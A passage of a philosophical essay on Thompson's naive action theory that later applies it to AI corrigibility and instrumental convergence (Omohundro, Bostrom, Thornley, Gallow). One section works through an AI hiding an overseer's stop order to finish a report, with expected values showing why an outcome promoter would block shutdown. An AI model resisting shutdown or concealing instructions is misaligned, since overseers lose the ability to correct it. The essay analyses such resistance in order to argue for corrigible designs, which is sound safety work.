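Thompson also has a view about what wanting is. Suppose that Martha crossed the street. Before she reached the other side, we could have said that she was crossing it, was trying to cross it, intended to cross it or wanted to cross it. Any of these could state her reason for stepping off the kerb, but, as with the omelette, "because she crossed the street" could not. Speaks thinks we need to explain why her having crossed the street cannot explain anything in this way, even though it can itself be explained.

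Thompson extends his idea of a developing process to psychological verbs. On his view, "wants to", "intends to" and "is trying to" all describe an action as incomplete, just as "is crossing" does. The action is "coiled up" in all these forms and "unfurled" in "Martha crossed the street".

Thompson's term "imperfective inexistence" adapts a phrase from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who spoke of the "intentional inexistence" of the objects of thought. We can think about things that do not exist, as when a child is afraid of a ghost. Thompson applies the idea to actions. While Martha is crossing the street, no complete crossing exists yet, and perhaps none ever will, but we have to mention crossing the street to say what she is doing. If she only wants to cross, we have to mention it to say what she wants. Thompson therefore classes wanting with movement rather than rest,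 or in his Greek terms, *kinesis* rather than *stasis*.

Thompson's own test for states suggests that wanting is a state, which he denies. "I was wanting to cross the street" is nearly as odd as "I was believing that it was raining". Thompson could reply that "wants to" does not itself describe an event, and that, like "is ...ing", it presents the crossing as incomplete, so we should not expect to be able to put "wants to" in the progressive.

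On Kawase's analysis, "Pierre wanted to make an omelette" represents Pierre and omelette-making, and it presents omelette-making as something that can be under way or complete and is so far incomplete. "Pierre was making an omelette" does all of that too. The word "wanted" adds that Pierre stands in the relation of wanting to omelette-making. Thompson thinks this addition makes the explanation more complex but no more accurate. A Davidsonian will say that the added relation is the mental state she had in mind.

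### A community with only naive explanations

Thompson imagines a community whose members give only naive explanations, to show that we need not understand wanting as a mental state. They have no words for wanting or intending, but otherwise they talk much as we do. They say "I did A" where we would, and they use "-ing" forms for falling leaves and moving planets as well as for people.

English speakers can treat an action as under way even when nobody is carrying it out at that moment. A man buying eggs on Saturday can explain why by saying, "I'm making an omelette tomorrow." Someone can say of a political activist who is taking a nap, "He is organizing the peasants."

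Such talk can become confusing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose a member of the community is cooking dinner but has not started frying. She says "I'm frying an egg because I'm cooking dinner", since frying an egg is part of what she is doing. But if someone asks whether she is frying the egg, she has to say no, because it is still in its shell. The community can avoid this confusion by adding phrases such as "I'm frying it later". She can say "I'm going to fry it" in the run-up to the frying, "I intend to fry it" at the planning stage, and "I want to fry it" even if she has not started planning.

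Thompson gives two arguments that "going to" marks how far along an action is, rather than just referring to the future. First, "She's heating the pan because she's going to fry an egg" gives her reason, but "because she will fry an egg" does not. Second, if it was ever true that someone *will* bake a cake, then she bakes one at some time, but if she *was going to* bake a cake, she may have changed her mind and never baked it.

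Speaks describes the final step slightly differently. Once people can say "going to", they may want to distinguish cases in which they expect the person to finish from those in which they do not, and the psychological verbs could mark that difference. On this reading, "She wants to bake a cake" partly expresses the speaker's doubts about whether there will be a cake. Either way, the community ends up with sophisticated explanations, and a philosopher could then conclude that these had been the basic ones from the start.

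The strategy comes from Sellars, who applied it to talk of appearances. A shopper who does not trust the lighting may say that a scarf *looks* blue, to avoid committing herself to its being blue. Some philosophers thought that remarks like this named something in the mind, a "sense-datum". According to the encyclopedia, Thompson thinks the belief-desire theory rests on a similar mistake, because its defenders treat a phrase that marks the stage of an action as the name of a state that motivates it. But someone who says "I think it's raining" commits herself to less than if she had said "It's raining", and she also reports what she thinks. Someone who says "I want to fry an egg" could likewise be placing the frying at an early stage and also reporting a desire.

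Thompson compares the growth of sophisticated explanation to the growth of an economy. Where people use credit, buying something is distinct from paying for it, and where they use money, the buyer is distinct from the seller. In barter, two people swap goods and neither distinction applies. Thompson argues that credit and money presuppose barter, but not the reverse. If a farmer swaps a hen for a coat, it would be absurd to insist that both parties are really buying, paying, lending and cancelling debts all at once. He thinks philosophers who disallow naive explanations make the same mistake.

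Speaks asks his students what the story is meant to prove. The story makes it plausible that people could understand naive explanations without having the concept of a want. Bianchin, who defends the ordinary psychology of beliefs and desires, also finds this plausible, provided that the argument about aspect succeeds. But the analogy with barter breaks down at an important point, because credit did not exist before people had the practice of lending, whereas a hungry baby wants milk long before it has any idea of wanting. Thompson's imaginary cooks might also have wants they could not talk about, and those wants might cause them to go to the kitchen. So even if Thompson is right about which concepts depend on which, Davidson could still be right about what causes people to act.

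### The end as completion

If wanting is wanting to do something, the cook's end is to make an omelette, not that an omelette should exist, and she achieves it by finishing what she is doing. This is close to Vogler's idea of a stopping point. Similarly, *Modeling progress* (Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal, 2022) says that verbs like "build" describe a series of stages leading to a culmination, after which the action can develop no further.

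Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal also connect each culmination with a resulting state. The cook has not finished making an omelette until there is one, so Thompson cannot leave states of the world out altogether. But on his account the omelette has to come from *her* making it. If she is practising for a cookery exam, a delivered omelette is no use to her, and she will carry on beating the eggs.

The two kinds of end also differ after the omelette is made. Someone who wants there to be an omelette still has a reason to keep the dog away from it, whereas someone who wanted only to make one has already done what she wanted. The difference is less clear during the cooking, because stopping the cook halfway also stops her from completing the omelette.

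Bianchin doubts that completion is enough to explain what makes an action intentional. A tree leans because it is falling, and a missile turns left because it is going to hit its target, though neither acts intentionally. He argues that people differ from trees and missiles because they represent their goals to themselves, as future events or states. Thompson's view of ends could survive this objection if the goal is an event, because a cook can have in mind *making an omelette* rather than *there being an omelette*. But it is much less plausible that every goal is an event.

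### Wanting the war to be over

Some wants do not seem to be wants to do anything. Speaks mentions someone who intends to be taller than Michael Jordan. "To be taller" describes a state, though Speaks considers such cases exceptions. Thompson could perhaps reinterpret a few of them. Someone who wants to be rich may want to *get* rich, and getting rich takes time and can be under way. But many people who want to be rich would be just as pleased to wake up rich.

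A woman's want for the war to be over is harder to reinterpret, because "the war to be over" describes a state of the world and mentions nothing for her to do. Thompson might call this a wish and say that wishes do not explain actions as wants do, but it could explain much of what she does. Suppose we ask why she is painting a placard. She says she is getting ready for a march, and that she is going on the march because she is campaigning against the war. Thompson would expect these answers, since each explains what she is doing by a wider action. But if we ask why she is campaigning, she will probably say that she wants the war to be over.

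She could say instead that she is helping to end the war, which is another wider action, but this does not capture what she wants. If the generals sign a peace treaty tomorrow for reasons that have nothing to do with her, she will be delighted and won't complain that they stopped her from finishing something. And if she finds out that giving money would shorten the war more than marching, she has a reason to stay at home and give money. So at least some of the time, she chooses what to do by how well it promotes an outcome.

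Thompson is right that wanting to make an omelette differs from wanting there to be one, and that "want" often has the first meaning where philosophers assume the second. But people have both kinds of want, and one often leads to the other. The woman wants to go on the march *because* she wants the war to be over. An agent might have only wants to do things, but the grammar of "want" is no reason to expect a person or an AI system to be like that.

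## The case for beliefs and desires, and the replies to it

A follower of Davidson can agree that people want *to do* things, rather than wanting the world to be a certain way, and still think a want is a state of mind that causes them to act. Davidson's own argument for this starts from the fact that people often have reasons they don't act on.

### Acting on one reason out of several

Suppose the friend in the kitchen has two reasons to break the eggs. She could make an omelette with them, and her flatmate has asked her to use them up before they go off. She breaks them only to make the omelette. The request is a reason she has, but it is not the reason she acts on. Davidson challenged his opponents to explain this difference. His own answer was that the reason she acts on causes her to break the eggs and the other reason does not. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian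 Anti-Causalism*, treats this as an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are.

Queloz distinguishes finding out which reason someone acted on from saying what makes it her reason. We can often do the first without looking for causes. Wittgenstein imagined walking along a river with a student, James Taylor, who suddenly stretched out his arm and pushed him in. Taylor might have subconsciously hated him, or might have been pointing at something. Wittgenstein would accept that Taylor was pointing if there was a church steeple in view, Taylor had never seemed unfriendly and he usually told the truth.

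It is harder to say what makes it true that Taylor was pointing. Queloz draws from Wittgenstein the view that a person's reason is the one that makes the best sense of everything else she says and does, including what she would say if asked. A causalist can reply that these patterns are only evidence of what caused the action. Queloz thinks the two sides differ in temperament as well as method, because causalists look for the mechanism behind a movement while their opponents look at the pattern around it. Thompson also looks at the wider pattern, since he explains breaking the eggs by the larger thing the friend is doing.

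His account easily handles the flatmate's request. The friend is making an omelette and is not doing her flatmate a favour, so only the omelette-making can explain why she is breaking the eggs. But suppose she is also emptying the fridge before a holiday. Breaking the eggs contributes to both, yet she might be breaking them only because she is making an omelette. In *Some objections to naive action theory*, Speaks (2009) asks what makes it true that someone is doing A because she is doing B, beyond the fact that she is doing both, and is disappointed that Thompson gives no indication.

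It doesn't help to add that she would not be doing A if she were not doing B. A man who breaks his nose because he tripped on a rug would not have broken it otherwise, but tripping was not his reason for breaking it. Speaks also imagines that we have a complete list of everyone's actions and mental states, and of what caused what. On Davidson's early theory, we could use the list to work out which actions were intentional, apart from some awkward cases. It is not clear what else we would need to know on Thompson's theory.

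The awkward cases are a serious problem, though. Suppose the friend wants to smash her flatmate's favourite bowl, and the thought of doing it makes her so nervous that she drops the bowl. Her desire and belief caused the bowl to break, but she did not break it for a reason. Davidson's followers say that a desire must cause an action in the right way. According to Queloz, they have struggled to explain what the right way is without relying on the idea of acting for a reason.

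Asarnow, who defends the causal theory, describes another case in which causes are not enough. Someone walks to the library because he wants to borrow a book, and keeps to the sunny side of the street because he wants to avoid the ice on the shady side. Both desires helped to cause this one walk, but avoiding ice was not his reason for going to the library. Asarnow concludes that a desire must also rationalize the action under a particular description. The dissertation *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* makes the related argument that a causalist needs the idea that some reasons motivate more strongly than others to explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another, and that her opponents can use that idea too.

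So Davidson's challenge shows how much Thompson leaves to the word "because", though it does not establish that reasons are causes. This can matter in practice, since what the friend does with the eggs if her holiday falls through depends on why she was breaking them. She will put them back if she was breaking them only to empty the fridge, but not if she was breaking them only for the omelette. Someone who cancels one of a robot's two jobs would similarly need to know the robot's reason for acting.

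Queloz proposes a compromise that might suit Thompson. He argues that an explanation can be causal even if the reason it cites is not a cause, as long as it mentions something about the person that is connected with the events that caused her to act. Thompson could accept this and maintain that her reason is that she is making an omelette, but he would still need to answer Speaks.

### The sandwich with no jelly

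Speaks's notes also contain an argument about actions that fail. A man says he is getting a knife because he is making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, then discovers that there is no jelly. If he was not really making a sandwich, his explanation was false, because "P because Q" is true only if both P and Q are. But he was getting the knife for a reason, and he certainly *wanted* to make a sandwich. It would be odd if his reason for getting the knife depended on whether there was any jelly. The want therefore seems to have been his real reason, and it would have been his reason even if there had been jelly.

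Speaks compares this with the argument from illusion, an old argument that people never directly perceive material things. The two run in parallel:

| | Perception | Action |
|---|---|---|
| When things go wrong | Someone who hallucinates a dagger is not directly aware of a material thing. | Someone who is not making a sandwich cannot be getting a knife because he is making one. |
| What the cases share | Someone who sees a real dagger is aware of the same sort of thing. | Someone who is making a sandwich has the same reason for getting a knife. |
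| Conclusion | Nobody is ever directly aware of a material thing. | Nobody's reason for getting a knife is ever that he is making a sandwich. |

Thompson generously states the argument against his own view in a passage quoted in *Life and Action, again*. Its premise is that a person must grasp his own reason, "even if only inarticulately". A man at a pump may wrongly think he is refilling the house's water supply, and he may grasp exactly what he would grasp if he were refilling it. If so, his reason must be something present in both cases, and the obvious candidate is that he wants to refill it.

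Thompson replies that this reasoning would rule out intentional action altogether. Suppose instead that all the knives are dirty and the man never gets one. It is then false that he is getting a knife because he wants to make a sandwich, since he is not getting one. He must still have had a reason for *something*, and the natural suggestion is that he had a reason for trying to get a knife. But if his reason must be the same whether or not he succeeds, then even a man who gets a knife has a reason only for trying. The same applies to every action, so nobody would ever have a reason for acting. Since intentional actions are the ones to which questions about reasons apply, there would be no intentional actions either.

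Thompson considers this absurd, though Speaks asks whether it is. A determined causalist could say that our reasons are only reasons for trying, and that whether we succeed depends on the world. Davidson could not easily say this, because he set out to explain actions. Speaks also points out that the reply shows that something is wrong with the argument, but not what.

One questionable claim is that the successful man and the unsuccessful man must have the same reason. Disjunctivists reject the corresponding claim about perception. They say that seeing a dagger and hallucinating one can be impossible to tell apart without having an experience in common. Hornsby (2007) takes this approach to reasons in *A disjunctive conception of acting for reasons*. On such a view, the man's reason could be that he is making a sandwich if he is making one, and something else if he only thinks he is. But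 then it looks like a coincidence that he goes to the same drawer in either case. Thompson answers that wanting to make a sandwich and making one are not so different, because both involve a sandwich-making that is still incomplete. This answer helps only someone who already accepts his view of wants.

The argument also covers fewer failures than it seems to. A man interrupted halfway through *was* making a sandwich, just as the cook who never finished her omelette was making an omelette. The naive explanation is false only when things go so badly that he was never making a sandwich at all, and people might disagree about whether a missing jar of jelly is that bad. Even if it is, we don't have to explain what he did by what he wanted. He was trying to make a sandwich, as everyone who succeeds in making one is. Trying is something he was doing, so "he was getting a knife because he was trying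 to make a sandwich" works for both success and failure without mentioning a state of mind. A causalist will ask what made it an attempt to make a *sandwich*, but that requires a further argument.

In *The Argument from Slips*, Amaya describes a man who has just moved house and, out of habit, drives from work to his old address. He knows where he lives, wants to get there and can drive well. Everything seems normal to him until he approaches the wrong driveway, and a passenger who didn't know he had moved would notice nothing either. The same drive would have been a success if he had meant to collect something he had left behind. Amaya concludes that slips and successes both involve a competent attempt to carry out an intention. He is arguing against Anscombe and her followers, who hold that a person's reasons are part of what makes her action the action it is.

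Slips are a harder problem for Thompson than the missing jelly. If we ask the driver at the traffic lights why he is turning left, he will say that he is driving home. This is partly true, since he set off for home and has not given up. Yet turning left is neither part of driving to his new house nor preparation for it. Thompson could say that the man is driving home badly, because a wider action sets a standard that the things people do in the course of it can fail to meet. But we still have to explain the wrong turn, and to do that we must mention both where he meant to go and where he was going.

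### Believing that one is doing it

Kieran Setiya objects that the belief-desire theory leaves out a belief. He holds that whenever someone acts for a reason, she does something in the belief that she is doing it. The theory doesn't explain why, since a desire for an omelette and a belief about how to get one could cause her to break some eggs without believing that she was breaking them. Speaks thinks Thompson's theory has the same problem. "She broke the eggs because she was making an omelette" relates two actions, and nothing in that relation obviously requires her to believe anything. Someone who acts for a reason also seems to believe that she is acting for *some* reason, even if she is wrong about which, and Thompson would have to explain that too.

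One could deny that agents always know what they are doing. In an example of Davidson's, a man presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies, and has no idea whether he is succeeding. If he succeeds, he makes ten copies intentionally. But the man does believe that he is writing, which is enough for Setiya, who requires only that the agent do *something* in the belief that he is doing it.

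Thompson's supposition that people must grasp their own reasons would provide the missing beliefs. But he grants it only for the sake of argument, as a rule about how the reason-giving "because" works, and does not explain why there should be such a rule. According to Amaya, Anscombe's followers base their explanation on her remark that practical knowledge is the cause of what it understands. They take "cause" in Aristotle's sense of a formal cause, which makes a thing what it is, as a statue's shape makes it a statue of a horse. On this view, the friend's knowledge of what she is doing is part of what makes her movements with eggs and a whisk a case of intentionally making an omelette, so she does not first make an omelette and then notice that she is making one.

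This is a good answer to Setiya, but it makes Thompson's theory less purely a theory of actions, because it makes thought part of the action. Speaks mentions a more ambitious possibility, that Thompson might explain belief itself in terms of intentional action. That would be hard for someone who contrasts belief so sharply with wanting. It would be simpler for Thompson to admit that acting intentionally requires some knowledge or belief. He would lose little, since believing that one is making an omelette is quite different from wanting the world to contain one.

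### Bianchin's missile

Bianchin's objections come from a symposium on *Life and Action* that began with a workshop at Luiss University in 2013. *Introduction* (Bianchin and Testa, 2015) describes the symposium's six essays. None of them is a reply by Thompson, so his defenders have to rely on the book to answer the objections.

Bianchin describes a missile that turns left because it is going to hit its target, which seems to fit Thompson's definition of an intentional action. Thompson accepts that the contrast between what is under way and what is complete applies to missiles and falling trees as well as to people, so this contrast cannot be what makes walking to school intentional.

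A defender of Thompson can correctly say that the missile has no reason for turning, so this is not the "because" in Thompson's definition of intentional action. But it is the same "because" that Speaks found unexplained. Bianchin also thinks that people must have some favourable attitude towards their goals, besides representing them. Someone who has to make the intention behind his walk explicit will say that he is walking down the street *in order to* go to school.

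However, representing a goal does not distinguish people from missiles as clearly as Bianchin's argument requires. A guided missile will follow a car that drives off, whereas a falling tree will land in the same place regardless, so the missile must carry some record of where its target is. The distinction therefore depends on the favourable attitude, and it is no easier to say what it takes for a machine to have one than to say what it takes for a machine to have a reason.

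The missile is also a real example of how our explanation of a machine's movements can differ from how the machine selects them. We can correctly say that it is turning because it is homing in on its target, but its guidance system may select every turn by how much closer the turn will bring it to the target.

Bianchin's most general complaint is that an explanation should not presuppose what it explains, so one cannot explain action by action. This is too strong as an objection to particular explanations. A forester can explain one fire by another without circularity, and the friend can explain breaking eggs by making an omelette. The complaint has more force against the definition, which defines doing something intentionally in terms of something else the agent did for a reason. Davidson hoped to do better by defining intentional action in terms of causes and mental states, but his pro-attitudes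 are attitudes towards actions, so he also needed some idea of what an action is. Bianchin suggests that Thompson may be inviting philosophers to describe the larger whole an action belongs to, rather than explaining the action by something behind it. If so, Thompson and Davidson disagree less than either side supposes, but Thompson has not shown that beliefs and desires don't explain actions.

### Deciding what to do

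People often deliberate before they act, and Bianchin argues that deliberation needs propositions. His example is a practical syllogism, a piece of reasoning that ends in action. Its premises are that dry food is good and that this is dry food, and its conclusion is either "this is good" or "eat this". We can check that the reasoning is valid only because the premises are complete thoughts built from recurring parts, such as "dry food". Thompson explains the parts of an action by the whole action, and Bianchin cannot see how such explanations would provide premises for an argument.

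But a cook can reason from what she is doing. She is making an omelette for two, an omelette for two takes four eggs, and there are three in the fridge, so she had better buy another. Each premise is a proposition, and none reports a desire. The two premises about dry food don't report one either. Bianchin has a good argument that people who deliberate need beliefs, and Thompson has no reason to deny that they do.

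The cook's decision to make an omelette is harder to explain. Before she chose, she was making neither an omelette nor pancakes, so neither action could explain her choice. She may already have been making breakfast, but pancakes would have done just as well. Presumably she chose what she felt like eating. If so, a wider action such as making breakfast can settle broadly what she does and leave much to her preferences.

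The blog post *Thompson's "Naïve Action Theory"* raises a similar worry about the widest actions. If someone is making an omelette and is not doing anything wider, the explanation could be a desire to stop being hungry, as a Davidsonian would say, or what the philosopher John McDowell calls a conception of how to live. The blogger rather likes the idea that an agent's whole life explains her widest actions, but wonders why the theory would still be naive if the explanation has to end with something other than an action. Hurley complains that Thompson gives an account only of "relative rationalization". Breaking eggs makes sense for someone making an omelette only if making an omelette makes sense too, and naming a still wider action postpones the question.

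Anscombe thought the widest action must have a point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man at the pump in her example is poisoning the people in the house to bring about a change of regime, and he may hope that this will lead to a better future. Anscombe did not treat that hope as one more layer of his action, because he may have little idea how that would happen. Vogler, by contrast, thinks the only reasons an agent needs are those that show a step to be part of what she is doing or a means to it. Vogler accepts the consequence that a thoroughly wicked person may be perfectly rational.

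Thompson's definition allows for actions that are not part of any wider action. A Davidsonian's explanations also end somewhere, since someone who wants to stop being hungry may have no further reason for wanting that. But the Davidsonian at least identifies something that starts the agent acting, whereas Thompson has to look outside his theory of action for it.

### Bratman's plans

Bianchin's alternative draws on Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention. Bratman agrees with Thompson that philosophers have paid too little attention to actions that take time, but he explains these actions by states of mind. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment that forms part of a plan, not a desire, a belief or a combination of the two. A plan is usually sketchy at first, and the planner fills in the details as she goes. She keeps her plans consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and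 does not reconsider them without some reason.

Suppose the friend decides on Friday to make omelettes for brunch on Sunday. She stops thinking about pancakes, and she has to buy eggs at some point, though she need not decide yet where. When someone invites her out on Sunday morning, she declines. Bratman can explain all of this by her plan. Declining the invitation is awkward for a theory that explains actions as parts of larger actions, because it is neither a stage of making an omelette nor preparation for it. Thompson can point out that she would naturally say "I can't, I'm making omelettes on Sunday", which explains her refusal by something she is doing. But on Friday she hasn't started cooking, and if her omelette-making so far consists only in her being committed to it, it is hard to tell apart from a plan.

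Bianchin adds that plans are part of how acting seems to the person who acts. When he writes a sentence because he is writing a paper, he has the paper in mind, remembers what he has already written and thinks about what has to come next. He does not experience himself as what Bratman calls a "time-slice agent", who exists only for the moment. Bianchin also cites Alvin Goldman's suggestion that believing something may feel different from desiring it, so that people know their own beliefs and desires directly rather than only inferring them to explain behaviour. If that is right, Thompson is unfair to call explanations by desire "sophisticated", because desires are familiar to us. However, familiarity does not settle which idea comes first. Nearly everyone is more familiar with money than with barter, but Thompson can still argue that we need the idea of exchange to understand money.

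So Thompson could be right about the order of the concepts while Bratman is right about how people keep a long action going. Bratman's account is also more helpful to anyone who hopes to build an agent of Thompson's form. He describes states that could make an agent's wider actions limit its choices from one day to the next. These states are intentions *to do* things, so a planning agent need not be an outcome promoter. But plans are useful to people partly because they are stable. The friend would never make the omelettes if she reconsidered brunch every time someone suggested something else, and an AI system with equally stable plans would need a way to distinguish an overseer's instruction to stop from another distraction.

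## The case that an agent of this form would accept correction

People usually expect AI systems to resist correction because of their goals, not because their plans are stable. The worry is that an AI will understand that its overseer wants it to stop, but disobeying will still serve its own goals better. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for this in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument more generally in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012).

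### Why an outcome promoter would resist

Omohundro reasoned from microeconomics rather than from the psychology of machines. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that a system stops making progress towards almost any objective once it is destroyed or disabled. A rational system therefore has a reason to stay in working order, even if nobody programmed it to care about survival. Omohundro called tendencies like this "drives". Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an urge that one has to resist. Filling out a tax return helps most people avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

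Applied to shutdown, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent has a final goal, something it values for its own sake, and this goal extends some way into the future.
2. In many situations, the agent will be able to make the goal more likely if it is still running.
3. So shutting the agent down would often make the goal less likely.
4. The agent chooses whatever gives its goal the best chance, allowing for costs.
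5. So the agent will often try to avoid shutdown.

The argument about modification is similar. An agent is more likely to pursue its present goals in the future if it still has them, which gives it a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the extreme case, an agent that cares only about maximizing a utility function. It will never choose an action that it can foresee would alter the function, because afterwards it would no longer be maximizing the function it has now. Bostrom allows some exceptions. An agent might, for example, change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because it has a final goal about what sort of agent to be.

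Both arguments depend on comparing two futures by the same standard, one in which the agent carries on and one in which it does not. The goal must therefore be something that can come about, or fail to, while the agent does nothing, such as "There is a finished report." Bostrom even suggests that a software agent need not care much about its own survival as a particular program, since an exact copy with the same goals would serve just as well. That makes sense only if the result matters and not who produces it.

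*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that relies on the same assumption. The agent in the theorem can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone or press it. Thornley proves that, under six conditions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Five of the conditions are familiar, such as that the agent's preferences are transitive. The sixth is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button. An agent that cares *how* it comes to stay switched on does not satisfy this condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

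### An order to stop writing

Suppose an AI is writing a report when its overseer tells it to stop. It gives a finished report the value 1 and no report the value 0. If it complies, there is still a 0.6 chance that someone finishes the report, perhaps because a colleague takes over. If it blocks the order, say by hiding the message and carrying on, the chance rises to 0.95, but the effort of blocking subtracts 0.05 from the value of the outcome.

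| What the AI does | Chance of a finished report | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Blocks the order | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

An outcome promoter blocks the order, and would do so whenever the penalty for blocking is below 0.35. It need not value its own survival or wish the overseer harm to do this. If a more reliable colleague would finish the report with probability 0.92, the AI would comply, but only because the report would then be likely enough to get finished without it.

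The overseer might try to solve this by making the AI value obedience as well. In this example, obedience would have to be worth more than 0.30. If a finished report is worth *V*, the gap between blocking and complying is 0.35*V* − 0.05, so a report worth 10 requires obedience to be worth more than 3.45. The overseer would need to know how much the AI values reports to set the value of obedience high enough, but she most needs to correct the AI when she has got its values wrong.

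Giving the AI a goal that mentions its own action doesn't help either. If it values only being the one who finishes the report, and complying means that it never will, then complying is worth 0 and blocking is still worth 0.90. Thompson holds that the cook's end is to complete her own omelette-making, but an agent that maximized the chance of completing what it was doing would be even harder to stop than one that didn't care who finished. The case that an agent of Thompson's form would accept correction has to rest on how a wider action gives the agent reasons.

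### When the overseer calls off the report

A taxi driver is taking a passenger to the airport when she learns that her flight has been cancelled and asks him to take her home. A minute ago, he changed lanes because he was driving her to the airport. That still explains the lane change, but it can't be his reason for anything he does from now on, because he is no longer driving her there. He does not look for another way to get her to the airport, and he does not go there without her. We need not suppose that he still wants her to reach the airport but has a stronger desire to please her.

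An agent of Thompson's form would respond to its overseer in the same way. Suppose it is looking up a figure because it is writing the report. This naive explanation holds only while the wider action, writing the report, is in progress. Once the overseer calls off the report, "I'm writing the report" is no longer true, so it no longer gives the AI a reason to look up the figure or to hide the overseer's message. The AI does not compare 0.90 with 0.60, because it was not choosing actions by how likely they were to produce a report. Making the report ten times as valuable would change nothing, because the AI would still have no reason to continue that obedience would need to outweigh.

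Thorstad describes a dog that picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it than not, but *given* that his owner has asked him to drop it, he would rather drop it. Thorstad thinks that arguments like Thornley's leave out these conditional preferences. An AI might take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, or it might care about respecting what people ask of it. But in either case it could still carry on if it thought the overseer was mistaken or cared more about something else. If its reason for carrying on lapsed instead, the AI would not have to agree that stopping was better in order to stop.

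Nothing in the form gives the agent a reason to start another report after this one, or to see that other people finish theirs. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. That agent always has a use for more time and more metal, whereas an agent filling an order for a box of paperclips is done when the box is full. The second agent would also have less reason to resist modification. If an overseer plans to retrain an AI tonight so that it never writes reports again, this does not interfere with the report it is writing this afternoon, though an AI that valued finished reports in general would want to stop the overseer.

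Part of this advantage comes from having a small task rather than from acting in the way Thompson describes. Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" applies even to a robot with a modest goal. But as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, survival is useful to that robot only until it has fetched the coffee, while agents with broader goals would pursue survival and resources for much longer. An outcome promoter with a small goal might therefore be harmless once the coffee has arrived. Until then, when people may most want to switch it off, it has a reason to stop them.

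A follower of Davidson could also explain the taxi driver. The driver has a favourable attitude towards taking passengers where they ask to go, and this passenger now wants to go home. So reasons that lapse are not evidence against the belief-desire theory, and someone who accepts that theory could try to build an AI with desires like the driver's. On Thompson's account, such an agent is an ordinary one, rather than an outcome promoter with a safety feature added.

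The overseer also has to call off the right action. Suppose the AI is writing the report because it is preparing for a board meeting. If the overseer calls off only the report, the AI is still preparing for the meeting and might put the same material into a briefing note. A good human assistant might do the same, and her employer would probably be grateful. But if the overseer stopped the report because its contents were dangerous, she needed to call off more than the report.

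The passenger's change of mind ended the trip because the trip was hers. If the police had closed the road, the driver would still have been taking her to the airport and would have looked for another route. An AI that treated its overseer's order like a closed road could count getting past it as part of writing the report. The case for accepting correction therefore assumes that the overseer can end what the AI is doing, not merely obstruct it.

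### How far the convergence thesis holds

Thompson's form would matter less for safety if outcome promoters seldom resisted correction either. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test how far instrumental convergence holds. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires with a function that gives each way the world might be a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies them. He treats this function as a random draw from all the possible ones, then asks whether Sia, choosing among *n* acts, has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing a particular one. This is a weak test, because an act can pass even if she probably won't choose it.

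Desires that do not support the convergence thesis are easy to find. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would keep you waiting. Or suppose she wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, and pressing it makes her want only to press the right one. Then she can't satisfy her present desire without replacing it, so she has no reason to preserve it.

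But the thesis concerns what is likely, so Gallow looks for general tendencies. He finds that Sia's choices are biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving her desires and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including survival and resources. On these results, Sia is somewhat more likely to resist modification than shutdown. However, a switched-off system has no later choices to make, so the bias towards more choices may often favour staying on. Gallow accepts that having more choices and staying on can overlap in particular decisions.

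He also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about robbing a bank. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and the rule of law. In the report example, considerations like these increase the amount the AI subtracts from the value of blocking. If it minded deceiving people enough to subtract 0.40 in total, blocking would be worth 0.55, and it would comply. A defender of the convergence thesis can answer that nobody yet knows how to make sure an AI minds deceiving people that much.

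*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow that the argument does not need a bias across randomly chosen desires. If a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, shutting the agent down earlier leaves the goal less fully achieved, as a matter of logic. This is a good reply for the AI systems that people actually build, because developers train them for particular tasks, most of which take time. Gallow himself considers it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something random. His results show that we can't infer much about an agent from the mere fact that it has desires, but the report-writing AI still has a reason to block the order.

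Writing a report takes time for any agent, so shutting down an agent of Thompson's form would also leave its report unfinished. But the argument in *The Veto Variable* also depends on the agent counting this as a loss. A defender of Thompson can accept that the report will be unfinished but deny that the agent counts this as a loss once the overseer has called off the report.

Gallow also asks why a superintelligence would need desires at all. Perhaps Sia could play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to. He sets this possibility aside for the sake of argument. Thompson would not describe Sia this way, because he thinks that anyone who is intentionally writing an email wants to write it. But it is not obvious that a function from worlds to numbers can represent a want of that kind. If an agent of Thompson's form is possible, Gallow's results may not apply to it.

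### What it is to promote a goal

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument depends on an unexplained idea of promoting a goal. He gives the argument two premises:

- An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
- Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.

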